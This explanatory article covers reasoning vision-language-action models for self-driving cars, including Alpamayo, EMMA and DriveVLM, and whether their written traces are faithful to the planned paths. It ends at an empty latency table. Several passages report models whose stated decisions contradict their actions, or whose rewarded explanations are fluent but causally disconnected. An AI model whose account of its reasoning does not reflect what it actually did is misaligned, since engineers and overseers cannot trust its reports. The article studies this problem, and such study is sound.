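# Reasoning models in self-driving cars: whether written reasoning makes driving safer, and how to check it

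## What it means for a driving system to reason in words

A reasoning model for self-driving cars is a neural network that writes a short explanation of the road scene and of what the car should do, before or while it plans the car's path. Waymo, NVIDIA and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto have published such models since 2024. The work rests on the claims that putting a scene into words makes a model drive better, especially in rare situations, and that people can read the words to check the decision. Either claim could be true of a model without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

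### From separate modules to one network

Older self-driving cars divide driving among separate programs. Perception finds lanes, vehicles and people in the sensor data. Prediction estimates where moving vehicles and people will go. Planning picks a path, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, had about thirty software modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020).

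Each module in this design has a clear task, and engineers can often see which one failed. But problems arise where the modules connect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that the planner may never receive details that were in the original images. Engineers also have to anticipate what the car will meet. A modular car can react to a ball in the road only if its engineers included balls among the objects that the perception module detects.

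End-to-end driving treats everything from sensor input to action as a single learning task. The idea goes back to the late 1980s, when a network called ALVINN turned images of the road into steering commands. Most current systems instead output a trajectory, which is the car's planned path over the next few seconds, given as a series of timed positions. They often keep some internal structure, such as a map of the scene from above, but training adjusts all of it to improve the final driving.

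Developers train such networks mostly to imitate recorded human drivers. The recordings show competent people in sensible positions, so they contain very few examples of how to recover once the car has drifted half a metre towards the kerb. A small error therefore puts the car in a position the training data barely covers, the network's next output is worse, and the errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. Developers can reduce this problem by adding artificially disturbed positions to the training data.

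Rare events are harder to add. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many unusual driving situations for which there is little data. In *WOD-E2E*, the Waymo researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for difficult scenes such as construction zones, animals and furniture on the road. Their automatic search flagged 6,888 miles, and human reviewers rejected about 70% of what it found, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total. A network that learns by copying therefore has very few examples of these scenes to learn from.

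### A fallen tree in the lane

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give an example of what words might add. A fallen tree blocks the car's lane. The adjacent lane is clear, and the line between the two lanes is dashed, so the car may cross it.

A network trained only on recorded drives may have had no examples of a fallen tree. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, very likely has had some, because its training data covers a large part of what people have put on the internet, including storms, trees and traffic rules. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs actions, here a trajectory.

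A VLA's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes about the scene and its decision. For the tree, it might read: "A fallen tree blocks the lane. The left lane is clear and the line is dashed, so change lane to the left." Many models also produce a meta-action, a short label for the manoeuvre such as "change lane left". The trajectory then gives the positions that would take the car round the tree.

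After recognising the tree, the model still has to decide what to do. *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives fallen trees their own category in its dataset, and in its worked example the tree is still falling towards the car, so the right response is to brake at once. The model has to link the facts of the scene to the right manoeuvre, and a trace is supposed to spell out that link.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) makes the case for reasoning in words in full. It argues that this can make driving safer because the model can explore alternative outcomes in text before it commits to an action, and other software can check the text while the car is moving. It also argues that written reasoning helps oversight by giving people a rationale they can read. An engineer reviewing the tree scene could confirm that the model had registered both the tree and the dashed line. If the trace mentioned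 an open road, the engineer would know where to start looking for the error.

How important such checks are depends on who is responsible for the driving. In driver assistance, which is Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, a person watches the road and must step in when the system gets something wrong. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. In driverless operation, or Level 4, nobody in the car has to do either, at least on the roads and in the conditions the system is designed for. NVIDIA presents its model as a step towards Level 4, where no driver is waiting to overrule a bad trace about a tree. Software has to catch the mistake within moments, or engineers find it afterwards.

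### Tests against a recording and tests at the wheel

An open-loop test compares the model's planned path with a recorded drive, without letting the model drive. The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the two trajectories at matching times:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖pₜ − qₜ‖

Here pₜ is the planned position at time t, qₜ is the recorded one, and T is the number of positions. A path that is 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres off at four successive moments has an ADE of 1.5 metres. For models that produce several candidate paths, a common variant called minADE6 takes six and counts only the ADE of the one closest to the recorded path. This measures whether the candidates included a good path, but not whether the car would have chosen it.

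ADE is easy to compute and repeatable, but it measures error against one driver's choice, as if that were the only right answer. If the recorded driver stopped behind the tree and waited, a model that changed lanes safely would get a large error. If the driver steered round the tree instead, a path one metre to the left of the recording would score the same as a path one metre to the right, even if only one of them went through the branches. Xu and colleagues had experts rate three possible trajectories for such scenes from 0 to 10, and they score a model by how closely its path matches the ones the experts preferred.

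In a closed-loop test, the model's actions move the car and so change what it sees next. These tests usually run in a simulator, though driving on a real road is also closed-loop. A model that begins to pull out around the tree has to finish the manoeuvre from its new position, so the test shows how imitation errors compound. Guan and colleagues note that simulated scenes differ from real ones, results vary between runs, and the tests require a lot of computing.

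### From captions to causes

Written explanations of driving are older than VLAs. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues asked online workers to watch dashcam videos of human drivers and imagine themselves as driving instructors. The workers typed what the driver was doing and why in separate boxes, for example "The car slows down" and "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". The dataset, BDD-X, covers 6,984 videos and more than 77 hours of driving. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language of such explanations, notes that BDD-X has since become a benchmark for explainable driving.

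In the 2018 system, one network predicted acceleration and changes of course, and a text generator took those predictions as part of its input. The text was generated after the predictions, so it could not affect the driving. To keep the explanations faithful to the controller, the researchers either made the generator reuse the controller's attention (the image regions that weighed most in its output) or penalised it for attending elsewhere. They already distinguished "introspective" explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from "rationalizations", which justify its behaviour afterwards. They also admitted that their human-written explanations were often rationalizations, because observers, not the drivers, had written them.

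In 2024, driving systems began to write out their reasoning before planning a path. DriveVLM, from Tsinghua University and Li Auto, first describes the scene and analyses how the important objects might affect the car. It then plans in three steps: it chooses meta-actions from a list of 17, describes the decision more fully, and gives the positions along the trajectory. The model was slow and imprecise about distances, so its developers paired it with a conventional planner that refined the path at a higher rate.

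Later that year Waymo presented EMMA, a model built on Google's Gemini that, like DriveVLM, now counts as early work. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) represents nearly everything except the camera images as text, including the coordinates of the trajectory. The model's rationale has four parts: the scene, the critical objects and their positions, what those objects are doing, and one of 12 high-level decisions. EMMA learned from automatically generated rationales. Other models wrote the descriptions, and a simple algorithm worked out the decision from the path the recorded car went on to take.

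NVIDIA's researchers found fault with much of the training text then in use. Some of it was vague ("be cautious"), some cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and some referred to events that had not happened yet, because the labellers had seen the whole clip. For Alpamayo-R1, described in an October 2025 paper, they devised a format called Chain of Causation, which ties a driving decision to its observed causes. Each trace names at most one decision about speed and one about sideways movement, from a fixed list of fifteen, and may cite only what was visible before the decision. The list is detailed enough to separate a lane change from an "out-of-lane nudge", in which the car briefly crosses the line to get round a hazard and then returns. A fallen tree could call for either, depending on how much of the road it covers.

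In 2026 NVIDIA followed with Alpamayo 2 Super, a model with 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On November 10, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has 2 billion parameters and runs on a computer inside the car. To save time and computing power, the model writes a trace only when the situation needs one, so there is no text to check for routine stretches of road.

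### Functional and faithful reasoning

People want two things from a trace. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action.

In the tree scene, the trace is functional if the model drives better with it than without it, and faithful if the reasons in it caused the lane change. Foutter and colleagues propose testing faithfulness by removing the tree from the picture and leaving everything else unchanged. The car should then go straight. If it still changes lanes, something else was responsible, perhaps the route instruction or the movement of a car ahead.

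Passing that check is not enough, because the tree might cause the text and the path separately. The usual way of writing down a reasoning model shows how:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The symbol o stands for what the model observes, z for the trace and a for the trajectory; π gives the probability of each output. The last term contains both z and o, so the path may depend on the trace, but it may also come directly from the camera images, with the trace having no effect. Removing the tree changes o, so it would change both the text and the path even in a model whose text has no effect on the path. To isolate the effect of the text, a researcher has to use an intervention, which means changing one thing while holding the rest fixed. Here, that means overwriting the trace, keeping the images the same and checking whether the path changes to match. If the trace is faithful, replacing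 "keep lane" with "turn right" should produce a path that turns right.

Under the strictest version of the definition, the scene can influence the path only through the trace. This is probably too strict for driving, because the path depends on the distance to the tree and the width of the gap, and "Change lane to the left" gives neither. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, make the related point that "trash bin" and "stalled car" differ widely in meaning, but a car has to avoid both objects in the same way. A more workable standard would require the choice of manoeuvre to pass through the words but let the geometry come from the images.

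Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. Learning to write explanations may improve the internal features a model uses to plan, even if the written trace has no effect on the plan. Results from EMMA hint at this. Hwang and colleagues found that asking for a rationale improved planning, and that it made no significant difference whether the model wrote the rationale or the path first. A path written first cannot depend on a rationale that doesn't exist yet, so in that order any benefit must have come from training. The result doesn't show whether the rationale influences the path when the rationale comes first.

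A trace can also be a true account of a bad decision. Suppose the model misses a cyclist in the left lane, writes that the lane is clear, and pulls out because of that sentence. Investigators would learn from the trace exactly what went wrong, but it would not have protected the cyclist.

Some traces don't match the model's driving. When Foutter and colleagues edited a cyclist into a road scene, one model's written decision was to slow down, but it planned to speed up. Another model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, produced a written decision to yield, then steered without braking. A program can detect these mismatches by comparing the words with the path. Agreement is harder to interpret. Foutter and colleagues show that a faithful trace must be consistent with the action, but a consistent trace need not be faithful, because the model may have computed the path without using the text. Tang and colleagues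 call this risk post-hoc rationalization. If a trace gives a fallen tree as the reason for a lane change and the car then changes lanes, a reader can't tell from those two things alone whether the text affected the maneuver.

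## How a reasoning model gets from camera images to a path

Whether a trace can affect the path depends on how the developers connected the language model to the planner. Alpamayo-R1 is a good example because NVIDIA has published its architecture, labelling rules and training method, and researchers have run several of the later experiments on its successors. NVIDIA released the model in December 2025 and then renamed it Alpamayo 1. NVIDIA's accompanying technical summary, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), lists 8.2 billion parameters for the language model and another 2.3 billion for the action expert, the part that produces the trajectory.

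The model works through four items in a fixed order:

[images, past motion, reasoning, trajectory]

Each item can depend on everything to its left, so the text can depend on the images and the car's recent motion, and the trajectory can depend on all three.

### Images and past motion

Alpamayo 1 takes video from four cameras. Two face forward, one wide and one telephoto, and the other two face left and right. Each camera supplies four frames from the last 0.4 seconds. The model also receives the car's last sixteen positions and headings, recorded ten times a second, and can take text such as a command from the user.

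A language model works on tokens, small units such as a word, part of a word or a patch of an image. An encoder cuts each camera image into patches and turns them into tokens. In an example from *Alpamayo-R1*, a 448-by-280-pixel image becomes 160 tokens. A car with six to ten cameras could produce thousands of tokens per moment, all of which the model must process before it writes its first word. The paper therefore tests two ways of compressing the images. One merges all the cameras into a three-dimensional representation of fixed size, which takes 288 tokens per moment, or about 41 per image on a car with seven cameras. The other compresses several cameras and several moments together and needs as little as a twentieth of the original number of tokens. The default model uses neither, because the best choice depends on the number of cameras and frames.

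The language model underneath is Cosmos-Reason, which NVIDIA built for robots and vehicles. NVIDIA trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video to teach it how physical objects behave. For driving, the researchers added 100,000 examples that mark the critical objects in a scene and explain what the car should do next.

### The trace and the cache

The language model writes the trace one token at a time, choosing each token based on all the earlier ones. One trace from a construction site included the words "Ego is nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers". "Ego" is the engineers' word for the car itself. The traces are short, and NVIDIA allowed for 40 tokens when it timed the model.

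For each token, every layer of the language model computes and stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the layer processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys and mixes the values whose keys match best. The stored keys and values make up the key-value cache. Once the trace is complete, the cache holds entries for the image patches, the past motion, the instructions and the words of the trace.

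The action expert works from this cache. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) counts 36 layers in the language model. Each layer of the expert reads the full cache of the matching layer in the language model, as Kim, Son and colleagues explain in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026). The expert therefore receives the numbers that the language model computed while writing "nudge right", along with the numbers for everything else in the sequence, rather than the words as an instruction.

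### From noise to a path

The expert's output is 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds:

a = {(aⁱ, κⁱ)}, i = 1, …, 64

In each pair, aⁱ is the car's acceleration and κⁱ is the curvature of its path, meaning how sharply the path bends. A curvature of 0.02 per metre corresponds to a circle with a radius of 50 metres. The software then works out the speed v and heading θ at each step:

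vⁱ⁺¹ = vⁱ + ΔT·aⁱ

θⁱ⁺¹ = θⁱ + ΔT·κⁱ·vⁱ + ½·ΔT²·κⁱ·aⁱ

Each time step, ΔT, is 0.1 seconds. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second on that curve of 50-metre radius and braking at 2 metres per second squared. After one step, it has slowed to 9.8 metres per second, turned by about 1.1 degrees, and moved 99 centimetres forward and 1 centimetre sideways. Repeating the calculation 64 times gives the positions that make up the trajectory.

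NVIDIA's researchers first tried having the model predict positions directly. Sensor noise in the recorded positions often made training less stable, and the car's controller smooths the path anyway. Predicting acceleration and curvature instead also rules out some impossible plans, such as one in which the car slides sideways.

To generate the 64 pairs, the expert uses a method called flow matching. It starts with random numbers and moves them in small steps until they form a usable plan. The update rule is

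aₜ₊δ = aₜ + δ·v(aₜ, o, Reason)

Here aₜ is the set of 64 pairs at stage t of the calculation. The value of t runs from 0, where the pairs are pure noise, to 1, where the plan is finished, and does not measure time on the road. The expert's network uses the current pairs, the observations o and the reasoning trace to compute v, the direction and rate at which each number should change (not the car's speed). The step size δ is 0.1 by default, so the expert makes ten updates.

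In training, the network learns v from recorded drives. The training program takes the controls a from a real drive, draws random noise ε, and mixes them:

aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

The correct direction at every point along this line is a − ε. If the recorded driver braked at −2 and the random number was 0.5, the correct direction is −2.5, and ten steps of 0.1 × (−2.5) lead from 0.5 to −2. The car has no recorded answer while driving, so the network has to estimate the direction from the half-finished plan and the cache.

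A different random start can lead to a different plan, which is useful when a scene has more than one good plan. With a fallen tree ahead, the car could stop or change lanes, but an average of the two plans might make it slow down while drifting halfway over the lane line. Alpamayo 1 generates one trajectory unless the user asks for more.

During training, the language model also learns to write out the path, using 128 tokens for the 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures. Putting the text and path in one sequence lets the model learn how they relate, in the same way that it learns which words follow each other. At run time, the expert generates the path instead, because it is faster and its paths are smoother. The path that the language model learns to write and the path that the car drives therefore come from different parts of the network.

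### Reasons written after the drive

NVIDIA's cars recorded how people drove but not why, so someone has to watch the video afterwards and supply the reasons. The rules for Chain of Causation labels mainly specify which parts of the video that person may use.

Labellers start from a keyframe, the moment just before a decision. If the driver brakes for a stopped vehicle, the keyframe is half a second before the car begins to slow. For a manoeuvre that takes longer to prepare, such as waiting for a gap in the next lane, they mark a period rather than a single moment. Each sample covers eight seconds, two before the keyframe and six after it.

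In the first stage, the labeller watches only the two seconds of past video and lists everything that could affect the driver's decision, such as other road users, traffic lights, signs, lane markings, roadworks or the planned route. In the second stage, the labeller watches all eight seconds and discards clips that show illegal or unsafe driving. For each remaining clip, the labeller identifies the driver's first decision after the keyframe and writes a trace that explains it, using only the causes listed in the first stage and any route instruction or traffic rule that applies. The labeller needs the later video because the past video is often consistent with several decisions, and only the driver's later actions show which one the driver made.

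A labeller who is allowed to take causes from the whole clip can easily give a reason the driver never had. Suppose a driver slows beside a parked van, and two seconds later a child runs out from behind it. A labeller who has seen the child will naturally write that the car slowed for the child, but the child was still hidden when the driver braked. Perhaps the van blocked the driver's view, or the driver was looking for a house number. A model trained on that label would learn to mention a child when there is none in its images, and would learn nothing about parked vans. NVIDIA's researchers call this problem causal confusion.

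Restricting the labeller to past video keeps the child out of the explanation but doesn't recover the driver's actual reason. The labeller knows what the driver did and picks a visible cause that fits, so the driver who was looking for a house number will still get a label about the van. Like the explanations in BDD-X, these labels are an observer's reconstructions, but with stricter rules about timing.

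When an action has several possible causes, the labeller chooses the most immediate one. If a car is third in a queue at a red light, the labeller records that it stopped for the car ahead, not for the light. A second annotator checks every human label, and experienced auditors also check 10 to 20% of them.

NVIDIA's researchers say that people need to verify only about a tenth of the data. Models such as GPT-5 label the rest. First, a program classifies the car's motion ten times a second with meta-actions such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and treats each change of meta-action as a possible keyframe. A vision-language model then receives the video, the car's path and the meta-actions. It is told to take the causes of the car's decision from the first two seconds and use the rest to identify the decision.

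To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. They report that its answers agreed with human judgements 92% of the time, and that the structured traces scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. The agreement with human judgements matters because GPT-5 or a similar model also wrote the labels.

The original dataset has 700,000 labelled video segments. By August 2026, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) listed about 3.7 million traces. In the released Alpamayo 1, the labeller still looks back two seconds while the model receives only 0.4 seconds of images, so a label could cite a cyclist who had disappeared behind a lorry before the model's first image.

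### Three stages of training

NVIDIA starts with Cosmos-Reason, which can describe a street but can't plan a path. In the first training stage, the language model learns to predict the 128 path tokens from recorded drives, and the action expert learns flow matching. The researchers block the expert's errors from changing the language model's weights, so the expert has to learn to use whatever the language model puts in the cache and can't correct the language model if it misreads the scene.

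The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on the Chain of Causation data. For each sample, the model learns to give a high probability to the labelled trace and the recorded path together:

L = −E[log π(Reason, a | o)]

The loss L is smallest when the model reproduces the label's text and the recorded path. This teaches the model to imitate explanations, which the researchers say has several weaknesses. The model can copy errors from automatic labels, memorise phrases that don't carry over to new situations, and mention objects that are not in the scene. They also point out that this stage doesn't directly force the text and the path to agree. One model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its planned path stopped halfway and did not continue.

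In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers for the same scene, and a program scores each one. The method, called GRPO, compares each score rᵢ with the average for the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its second-stage version to limit the effect of scoring errors. The score has three parts.

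The reasoning reward comes from a larger reasoning model, which acts as a critic. It uses the last camera images and the labelled trace to score the new trace from 0 to 5. A 5 requires both the right behaviour and the right causes. Because the label is the standard, a trace can lose marks for giving a good reason that the labeller didn't choose.

The consistency reward is 1 if the planned path matches the decision in the reasoning trace and 0 if it doesn't. A program converts the path into meta-actions and compares them with the decision it extracts from the trace. Both speed and steering must match, and the score is 0 if the program can't find a recognised decision. A model that writes "slow down" and then plans to speed up therefore scores 0. Like any consistency check, this one can't establish that the written reasoning caused the planned path.

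The trajectory reward scores the path itself:

r = λ₁·‖x − x*‖² + λ₂·[collision] + λ₃·J(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the planned path x and the recorded one x*. The second indicates whether the planned path hits anything, and the third measures jerk, the abrupt changes in acceleration that make a ride uncomfortable. All three terms grow as the driving gets worse, so the weights λ must be negative for the sum to work as a reward. The researchers found that they needed to combine the parts of the reward, because rewarding the reasoning alone raised its scores but made the paths follow it less often.

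Researchers often compare two released models, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, which differ in this third stage. *VLADriveBench* (2026) notes that they share an architecture, but the newer Alpamayo 1.5 adds reinforcement learning to make its text and actions agree. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1.5* says the newer model can also follow navigation guidance and answer users' questions.

### Other routes from text to action

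Developers have connected words to driving in several other ways, and the choice affects how directly the text can influence the path.

The simplest method is to have the language model write the path as text. EMMA does this, and so does Curious-VLA, a model from *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026). Curious-VLA takes one front camera image, 1.5 seconds of past motion and a driving intention. It then follows a fixed list of steps: it names the critical objects, explains the driving in about 100 words, chooses labels for speed and direction, and writes the car's positions for the next four seconds. The same network writes the explanation and the coordinates, and it has both the explanation and the camera image in its context when it writes the coordinates, so the path could depend on either or both.

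AutoVLA writes action tokens after its text. Each token stands for a half-second of movement from a fixed list, whereas each of Alpamayo's training tokens stands for one number. AutoVLA builds a plan by choosing one movement after another, somewhat as it would choose words. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at simple turns, observes that AutoVLA makes each plan independently of the last.

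In ORION, a language model describes and analyses the scene, then passes the result to a separate generative planner as a single planning token. The planner produces the path from that token. The token is a list of numbers rather than a word, so a reader can't tell from it how much of the written answer reached the planner.

The model in *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) first proposes a series of readable meta-actions, such as "keep speed". It then reasons in writing about what would happen if the car carried them out, and edits them before generating the path, for example to "slow down". An engineer can compare the two versions to see what the reasoning changed in the plan.

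Dual systems, such as the version of DriveVLM that works with a conventional planner, run a slow language model alongside a fast planner. The planner can react between the language model's answers, but the scene may have changed since the latest text was written. "Dual system" can also mean one network with two modes. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* uses the term this way for AutoVLA, which can answer quickly or write out its reasoning first.

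Tang and colleagues link post-hoc rationalization to models where a separate planner or action head produces the path. This suggests that the text is more likely to influence the path when it comes first in the same sequence. That order doesn't guarantee influence, though, because a network can learn to give earlier tokens very little weight.

### Writing only when needed

Some developers train models to decide for themselves when to write a trace, which they call adaptive reasoning.

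Alpamayo 2 Edge writes a full Chain of Causation only in complicated scenes, according to the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网 (Leiphone) in *英伟达博客发声* (2026). When the model classes a scene as routine, it outputs a single special marker instead. In both cases, the image encoder and the action expert run, and the car gets a 6.4-second path.

The model learns from its training data when to write an explanation, and NVIDIA has not described a separate program that judges how risky a scene is. The same network therefore interprets the scene and determines whether it needs an explanation. If it misses a cyclist, it may write only the routine marker, and engineers investigating the mistake would have no trace to read. NVIDIA used its larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, to write the training labels, and Leiphone warns that the small model can inherit the large one's biases.

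AdaThinkDrive uses reinforcement learning to learn when a reasoning trace is worth writing. *Counterfactual VLA* reports that supervised training is enough if the developers first identify the scenes where the model's own plans go wrong and add reasoning to those examples.

A model that can choose whether to reason can also end up making the same choice every time. AutoVLA's developers designed it to reason when a scene calls for it, but *LaWanle* found that the released version never did. On each of about 60,000 calls across three benchmarks, it wrote that the scene was straightforward and then output its action tokens. Alpamayo 1.5 writes a trace before every plan, but *LaWanle* found that the trace seldom mentioned the route, even when the car was about to turn, so how often a model writes reasoning is a poor guide to whether that reasoning addresses the decision it faces.

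### The path around the text

In Alpamayo, the action expert also has access to the images, because the cache holds the image tokens as well as the trace. *VLADriveBench* instead describes the expert as reading a set of vision features alongside the cache. In both descriptions, visual information can reach the path without passing through the trace.

Alpamayo 2 Edge uses this route whenever it skips the trace. Its action expert then produces a path from only the images, the motion, the navigation input and the routine marker.

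*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) describes a method that uses the same fact to control how much the text counts. At each of the expert's steps, the software computes the direction twice, once with the full cache and once with the entries for the trace removed. It then combines the two:

v = v₀ + w·(v₁ − v₀)

Here v₁ is the direction with the trace, v₀ is the direction without it, and w is a weight. A weight of 0 removes the trace's effect, a weight of 1 gives the model's ordinary path, and a weight above 1 exaggerates the trace's effect. The method needs no retraining because the expert can already compute a direction without the trace.

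Kim, Son and colleagues studied which parts of Alpamayo 1.5's language model are useful for writing and which for planning. Using 100 driving clips, they estimated how much removing each small component of the network would change the errors in writing and in planning, and ranked the components for each task. The two rankings largely agreed in the earlier layers and diverged in the later ones, where the components useful for writing drew mostly on text and those useful for planning drew on images, text and past motion. When the researchers shrank the language model by keeping only what was important for writing, it still produced good traces, but the paths got worse. This shows that a model can keep producing good explanations after damage to its planning, though it doesn't show what the expert would do if someone changed the words.

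## Why written reasoning might help a car, and why it might not

Even when a reasoning trace influences the car's path, it could make the driving worse, or have no effect on it except to make the car wait longer for a plan. Developers who build written reasoning into their models have several reasons to expect it to improve driving, but each reason has drawn a serious objection.

### What a car could gain from words

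One attraction of reasoning models is that their training data includes general information about things that recorded drives rarely show, such as fallen trees or loose horses. In an introduction for developers, NVIDIA calls reasoning models "implicit world models operating in a semantic space", meaning that they roughly represent how things behave, as concepts instead of positions on a map. A model may be able to combine what it learned about horses bolting with what it learned about traffic, even if no recorded drive showed a horse in traffic.

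Recognising a horse isn't enough to determine how hard to brake, though. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that large reasoning models may struggle with driving because they have little grounding in physical action. It adds that treating driving purely as a language problem overlooks lane geometry, traffic rules and the limits of the vehicle's motion. A pretrained language model's general knowledge is also stored in its weights, so a planner built on the model may benefit from that knowledge without the model writing anything.

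Another argument is that writing lets the model do more computation before it decides. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, 36 in Alpamayo 1, which limits how much work the network can do before it produces an output. When the model writes, the result of one pass becomes an input to the next, so a longer text allows more steps. *Alpamayo-R1* cites OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and argues that this extra computation often makes decisions more accurate. For example, with a tree in the lane, a van coming the other way and a cyclist behind, a driving model might have to work out who will reach the gap first before it can choose a manoeuvre.

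In practice, driving traces leave little room for such working out. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* reports that the model may write up to 256 tokens but uses between 11 and 20, about one sentence. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found these sentences very predictable. A two-layer draft model, working from the large model's internal state, could propose several tokens at once, and the large model accepted 5.6 of them on average. That suggests the large model's internal state determines much of the sentence before the model writes it. Longer traces might help more in hard scenes, but they would take longer to generate.

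Written reasons also give the network more to learn from. A recorded drive supplies a path, which for Alpamayo is 128 numbers, however much the images contain. A driver who brakes gently to a stop could produce the same 128 numbers at a red light, behind a queue or in front of a pedestrian crossing. A label that names the cause distinguishes these cases, and the network has to identify the right object to predict the words.

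Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLA-W0*, agree that a handful of action values is too little feedback for training a huge network, a problem they call a "supervision deficit". They train the network to predict future camera images, which gives it far more feedback and needs no written labels. Written labels can single out what mattered to the decision, whereas a network that predicts images must also learn about irrelevant details such as clouds and shop windows. But a label that gives the wrong cause trains the network to link the decision to that cause. And if written reasoning helps only by improving training, the car may not need to write anything on the road.

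People might want the text for checks and incident reviews even if it didn't improve the driving. For example, an engineer could search a fleet's logs for every trace that mentions an ambulance. DoNews' *物理AI重塑智驾* (2026), a Chinese industry column, describes the move to VLAs as a change from a black box to an explainable brain.

Such uses depend on the written reasoning being connected to the car's planned path. The *Latency Analysis* paper argues that people can't rely on the text as an explanation in ORION and several similar models, which compress the reasoning before it reaches the planner. It makes an exception for Alpamayo, although Alpamayo's action expert could still give the reasoning almost no weight.

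### Computation without new information

Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, raise a more fundamental objection. The model writes its trace using only observations it already has, so letting the action expert read the trace "adds computation, not information". If s is the true state of the road, o is what the model observes and z is the trace, then

I(s; z | o) = 0

The left-hand side measures how much the trace can add to a planner's knowledge of the road once the planner has the observations. It is zero because the trace is produced from those observations, the network's fixed weights and some random choices between words, and the weights and random choices have no connection to what is on the road at that moment. For example, writing about a parked van doesn't reveal a child hidden behind it. The weights also hold general facts, such as that children run out from behind vans,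 and writing may make those facts easier for the action expert to use.

Computation can help even when it adds no new information. The two numbers in 4,817 × 362 determine the answer, yet most people need pencil and paper to find it. A trace could help a driving model in the same way, but it's less clear that the action expert needs that help. In Alpamayo 1, the expert already makes ten passes over everything the language model computed from the images. When Lu and colleagues trained a driving model whose action expert couldn't read the text, it drove about as well as one that could, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning to write reasons.

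Lu and colleagues also describe an exception, text that serves as memory. In one task, a robot must press a button a certain number of times, but the current camera image doesn't show how many presses it has made. Models that kept a written record of their steps succeeded in 73 to 74% of attempts, compared with 8% for a model that kept none.

A trace from a second ago could also record that a cyclist has gone behind a lorry. This would give Alpamayo 1 information it otherwise lacks, since it receives only 0.4 seconds of images. But the driving models in the TacitVLA study discard each trace after use, so their text never carries information forward.

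Lu and colleagues suggest that a car could still write its reasons for people to read while already following the new path. The car would not have to wait for the text, but the text would have no part in choosing the path. An investigator would therefore be reading a second account of the scene by the same network.

### What words leave out and what they invent

Language is poorly suited to specifying distance and time. "Slow down for the pedestrian" could mean braking at 1 metre per second squared, which takes 96 metres to stop a car from 50 km/h, or at 6, which takes 16 metres. Even tokens designed for motion can be too coarse. In a comparison in *Alpamayo-R1*, a model that output its path as six tokens kept its acceleration within a comfortable range on 44% of paths, while a model of the same size that used flow matching did so on 97%. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation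 for Autonomous Driving* lists a persistent mismatch between language instructions and actions among the main limits of existing vision-language-action models.

Taking the distances from the images, as Alpamayo can, solves part of this problem. It works less well when the choice of manoeuvre depends on a distance. Whether to pull out around the tree may depend on whether the oncoming van is 60 or 90 metres away, and a trace that describes the lane only as "clear" doesn't include that distance.

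Written reasoning can also describe objects that aren't there, as sometimes happens with models trained only to imitate labels. If a trace mentions an imaginary pedestrian, the trace's entries still go into the cache. An action expert that has learned to brake for pedestrians in the text may then brake when the road ahead is clear, which is dangerous if a lorry is close behind.

Reasoning that leaves something out can be just as dangerous. In an example from *Alpamayo-R1*, one model's reasoning described steady traffic with no obstacles at a construction site where the car needed to move right to avoid the barriers.

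A planner can mistake a shadow for a pedestrian with or without written reasoning, and the mistake is easier to find afterwards if it is written down. But a false sentence can do more damage when the car's path depends more on the text. If developers weaken that dependence to limit the damage, the text explains less of what the car did.

A fluent explanation might also persuade people to trust a decision they ought to question. When NVIDIA's researchers rewarded only the reasoning, they got what they call "fluent but causally disconnected explanations". They didn't measure how readers react to such text, so the effect on trust remains a plausible worry.

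Showing the written reasoning to the driver would be riskiest in a Level 2 car, where a confident sentence on the screen could make the driver wait a second longer to intervene. A company could limit the risk by showing the reasoning only to its engineers, who can compare it with the car's recorded path.

### How far the car travels while the model writes

The car keeps moving while the model writes its reasoning. It can follow its previous plan, but it can't use new images to change that plan until the model finishes. In one second, a car travels 13.9 metres at 50 km/h and 33.3 metres at 120 km/h.

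The timings below come from different computers, so they don't show which model is fastest. The RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation graphics card, the H100 is a data-centre chip and the DGX Spark is a desktop machine. Jetson Thor is a compact computer for robots, and DRIVE AGX Thor is NVIDIA's computer for cars.

| Model | Computer | Time per plan | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
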